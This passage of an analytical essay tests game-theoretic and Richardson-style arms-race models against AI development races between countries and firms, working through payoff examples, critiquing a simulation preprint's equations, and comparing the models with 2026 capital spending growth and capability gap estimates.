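If its rival stays at the baseline, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff by accelerating and loses c, so it comes out ahead if the gain is larger than c. In an invented example where A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12.

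| What the two countries do | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates alone | 72 for that country, 48 for the other | 67 for that country, 43 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 55 each |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both get 60 when they could have had 70 by staying at the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 15, a country does better by staying at the baseline if it expects its rival to stay there, and by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate, so either restraint or a race can last.

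Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even if c is a million, because the model assumes that once one country has accelerated, the other adds no further risk by accelerating too. That assumption may well be wrong. If the added risk from the second country's acceleration reduced its own payoff by 20, it would stay at the baseline in this example, because it would gain only 12 in return. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

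They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it arrives, each country earns an interim return: C if both stay at the baseline, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If countries commit to one pace from the start, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

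With c at 10 and p at 0.9, the left side is about 0.22, so the baseline payoff per round has to exceed the payoff from accelerating alone by at least that much. For AI companies, accelerating alone probably has the higher payoff, since even a slightly better model seems to win a much larger share of the market. Restraint becomes easier if countries can instead punish a rival by accelerating in every later round. When AGI is likely to be many rounds away, restraint then only requires C to be larger than D.

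Abraham and colleagues call the model mathematically neutral and don't fit any of it to data. They assume that governments direct their companies' choices, which poorly describes American AI spending. The model also doesn't define how much faster "accelerated" is, so the word could mean an extra $1 billion or an extra $500 billion. The model can explain why two countries might both speed up, but it can't be checked against their budgets.

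### A simulation that cites Richardson

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint, names Richardson's work as an inspiration and has the same general form, with equations that update each country's position step by step. Each country has a development level, p, and an investment level, q. Its return R, cost C, profit and market share M in a given month are:

R = min(10,000 × p × e^(1 − q), 1 billion)

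C = 10 × p × e^q

profit = R − C

M = R / (the sum of all countries' returns)

The next month's levels are normally:

new p = p × (1 + 0.1M + 0.05q)

new q = q + a random number

The random number is between 0.1 and 0.3 if the country's market share is below 10%, between −0.1 and 0.1 if the share is above 30%, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. The program keeps q between 0 and 2.

Near the end of the race, a country whose return passes 900 million sets q to 2 and grows by 20% a month. Once one country has passed that mark, any country still below 700 million also sets q to 2 but grows by 10% a month. A country "dominates" when its return reaches 1 billion. A country that loses more than 1,000 in a month has a 10% chance of dropping out.

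Richardson's reaction term makes investment rise in proportion to a rival's level, and these equations have no such term. For most of the race, a rival's development affects a country's investment only through market share, so only relative position matters. Near the end, a rival's level has a direct effect, but only as a single jump to maximum investment, which every country still below 700 million makes when a rival's return exceeds 900 million. The equations also lack Richardson's fatigue term, because cost has no effect on investment. Cost affects only profit, and profit affects only whether a country drops out. Even at the highest investment level, a country's return is about 50 times its cost until it reaches the cap, so no country can make a loss. The preprint nevertheless lists the risk of countries dropping out among its key findings.

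The return equation also contradicts the text. Returns are described as growing with investment, but e^(1 − q) shrinks as q rises. If a country raises q from 0.6 to 2 at a given level of development, its return falls by about 75%, and its market share falls too.

Nothing in the model is fitted to data. The starting values are round numbers, such as a p of 1.0 for the United States and China and 0.8 for Germany. Comments in the program show that the author multiplied returns by ten and doubled the number of months from 60 to 120, yet the discussion still treats the results as describing the next five years. In ten runs, the United States dominated ten times, China nine and Germany seven, often all three at once. The preprint gives the United States a slight edge over China, but that edge is due to chance, because the two countries begin with identical values and follow identical rules.

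*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is closer to Richardson's equations, since it links an equation for attack to one for defence. But it concerns AI in finance, not spending on AI.

### A laggard with 10 units and a leader with 100

Suppose one side has 10 units and the other has 100. Under a simple level-driven rule, each side adds 0.3 units a year for every unit its rival has. Under a simple gap-driven rule, the side that is behind adds 0.3 units a year for every unit of the gap, and the side that is ahead adds nothing.

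To compare these with AI, we can measure arms by capital spending, as Richardson measured them by budgets. The 2026 plans and projections imply growth of about 75% for the four large American firms and 103% for China. The last row of the table applies those rates to 100 and 10 units.

| Rule | Laggard's yearly change | Leader's yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Level-driven, reaction only | +30 | +3 |
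| Level-driven, with fatigue of 0.5 and grievance of 10 | +35 | −37 |
| Gap-driven | +27 | 0 |
| AI spending growth in 2026 | +10 | +75 |

Both kinds of rule predict that the laggard will build much faster than the leader, but in AI spending the side with more is adding more. The level-driven rule would fit only if the leader's reaction coefficient were 7.5, which is as hard to believe as the values needed to fit the actual spending figures. No positive coefficient can make the gap-driven rule fit, because the leader has no gap to close.

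The figures look more like each side growing in proportion to its own size, which would happen if spending paid for itself or if investors backed whoever was already large. China's slightly faster percentage growth could be partly due to catching up, but better chip supply is a simpler explanation.

A more flexible gap theory can avoid this result. Fudenberg and Koh point to older models of research races in which falling behind discourages the laggard, so a large gap might lead it to spend less. China's spending is doubling, which does not suggest discouragement. But if a gap can make a laggard either speed up or slow down, the theory has to specify in advance which will happen. Otherwise it can explain any outcome. Richardson's equations have failed many tests against real budgets, but of the alternatives here, only Koubi's has been tested against the record of real programmes.

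The two simple rules differ most when rivals are equal. If both sides have 100 units, each adds 30 a year under the level-driven rule and nothing under the gap-driven rule. The four American cloud firms are much closer to each other in size than the two countries are, and all four raised their budgets by more than half in 2025. Those increases count against a purely gap-driven rule, but they are compatible with a reaction to rivals' levels, with the idea that rivals compete hardest when they are close, and with rising demand from customers.

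Gap models do better with capability than with spending. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a law for how the leader's advantage, G, changes:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

Here ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research (not a fatigue coefficient), and δ is the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads to the follower. The gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ and stays there.

In the paper's example, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. If the leader makes 12 months of progress a year, the follower makes about 1.6 months on its own. Most estimates of the American lead over China are close to nine months. For the gap to stay at nine months, the spread of knowledge would have to supply the other 10.4 months of progress each year, which makes δ about 1.16. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in about 21 months.

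This would help explain how Chinese models stay close behind, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. However, nobody has measured δ, and it may not be constant. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) proves that trailing developers catch up under certain conditions, including that they can still improve at a rate related to the size of their gap. That condition can fail if a developer is far behind and gains very little from further investment, which might happen if the leader kept its best methods secret or the follower could not get enough chips.
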